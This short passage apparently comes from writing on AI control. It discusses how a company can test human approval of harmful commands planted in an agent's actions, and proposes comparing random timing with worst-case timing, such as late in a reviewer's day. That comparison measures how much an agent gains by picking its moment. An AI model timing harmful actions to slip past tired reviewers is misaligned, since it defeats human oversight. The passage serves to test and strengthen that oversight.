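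The approval rate in a simulation depends on how convincing the planted commands are, so a company can get almost any rate it likes by choosing easy or difficult examples. The planted commands should resemble mistakes that agents have made. The company could plant half of them at random times and the other half at the worst times it can find, such as after the fiftieth prompt of the day. It could use the random half to estimate the approval rate for accidents, and the difference between the halves would show how much an agent could gain by choosing when to act.
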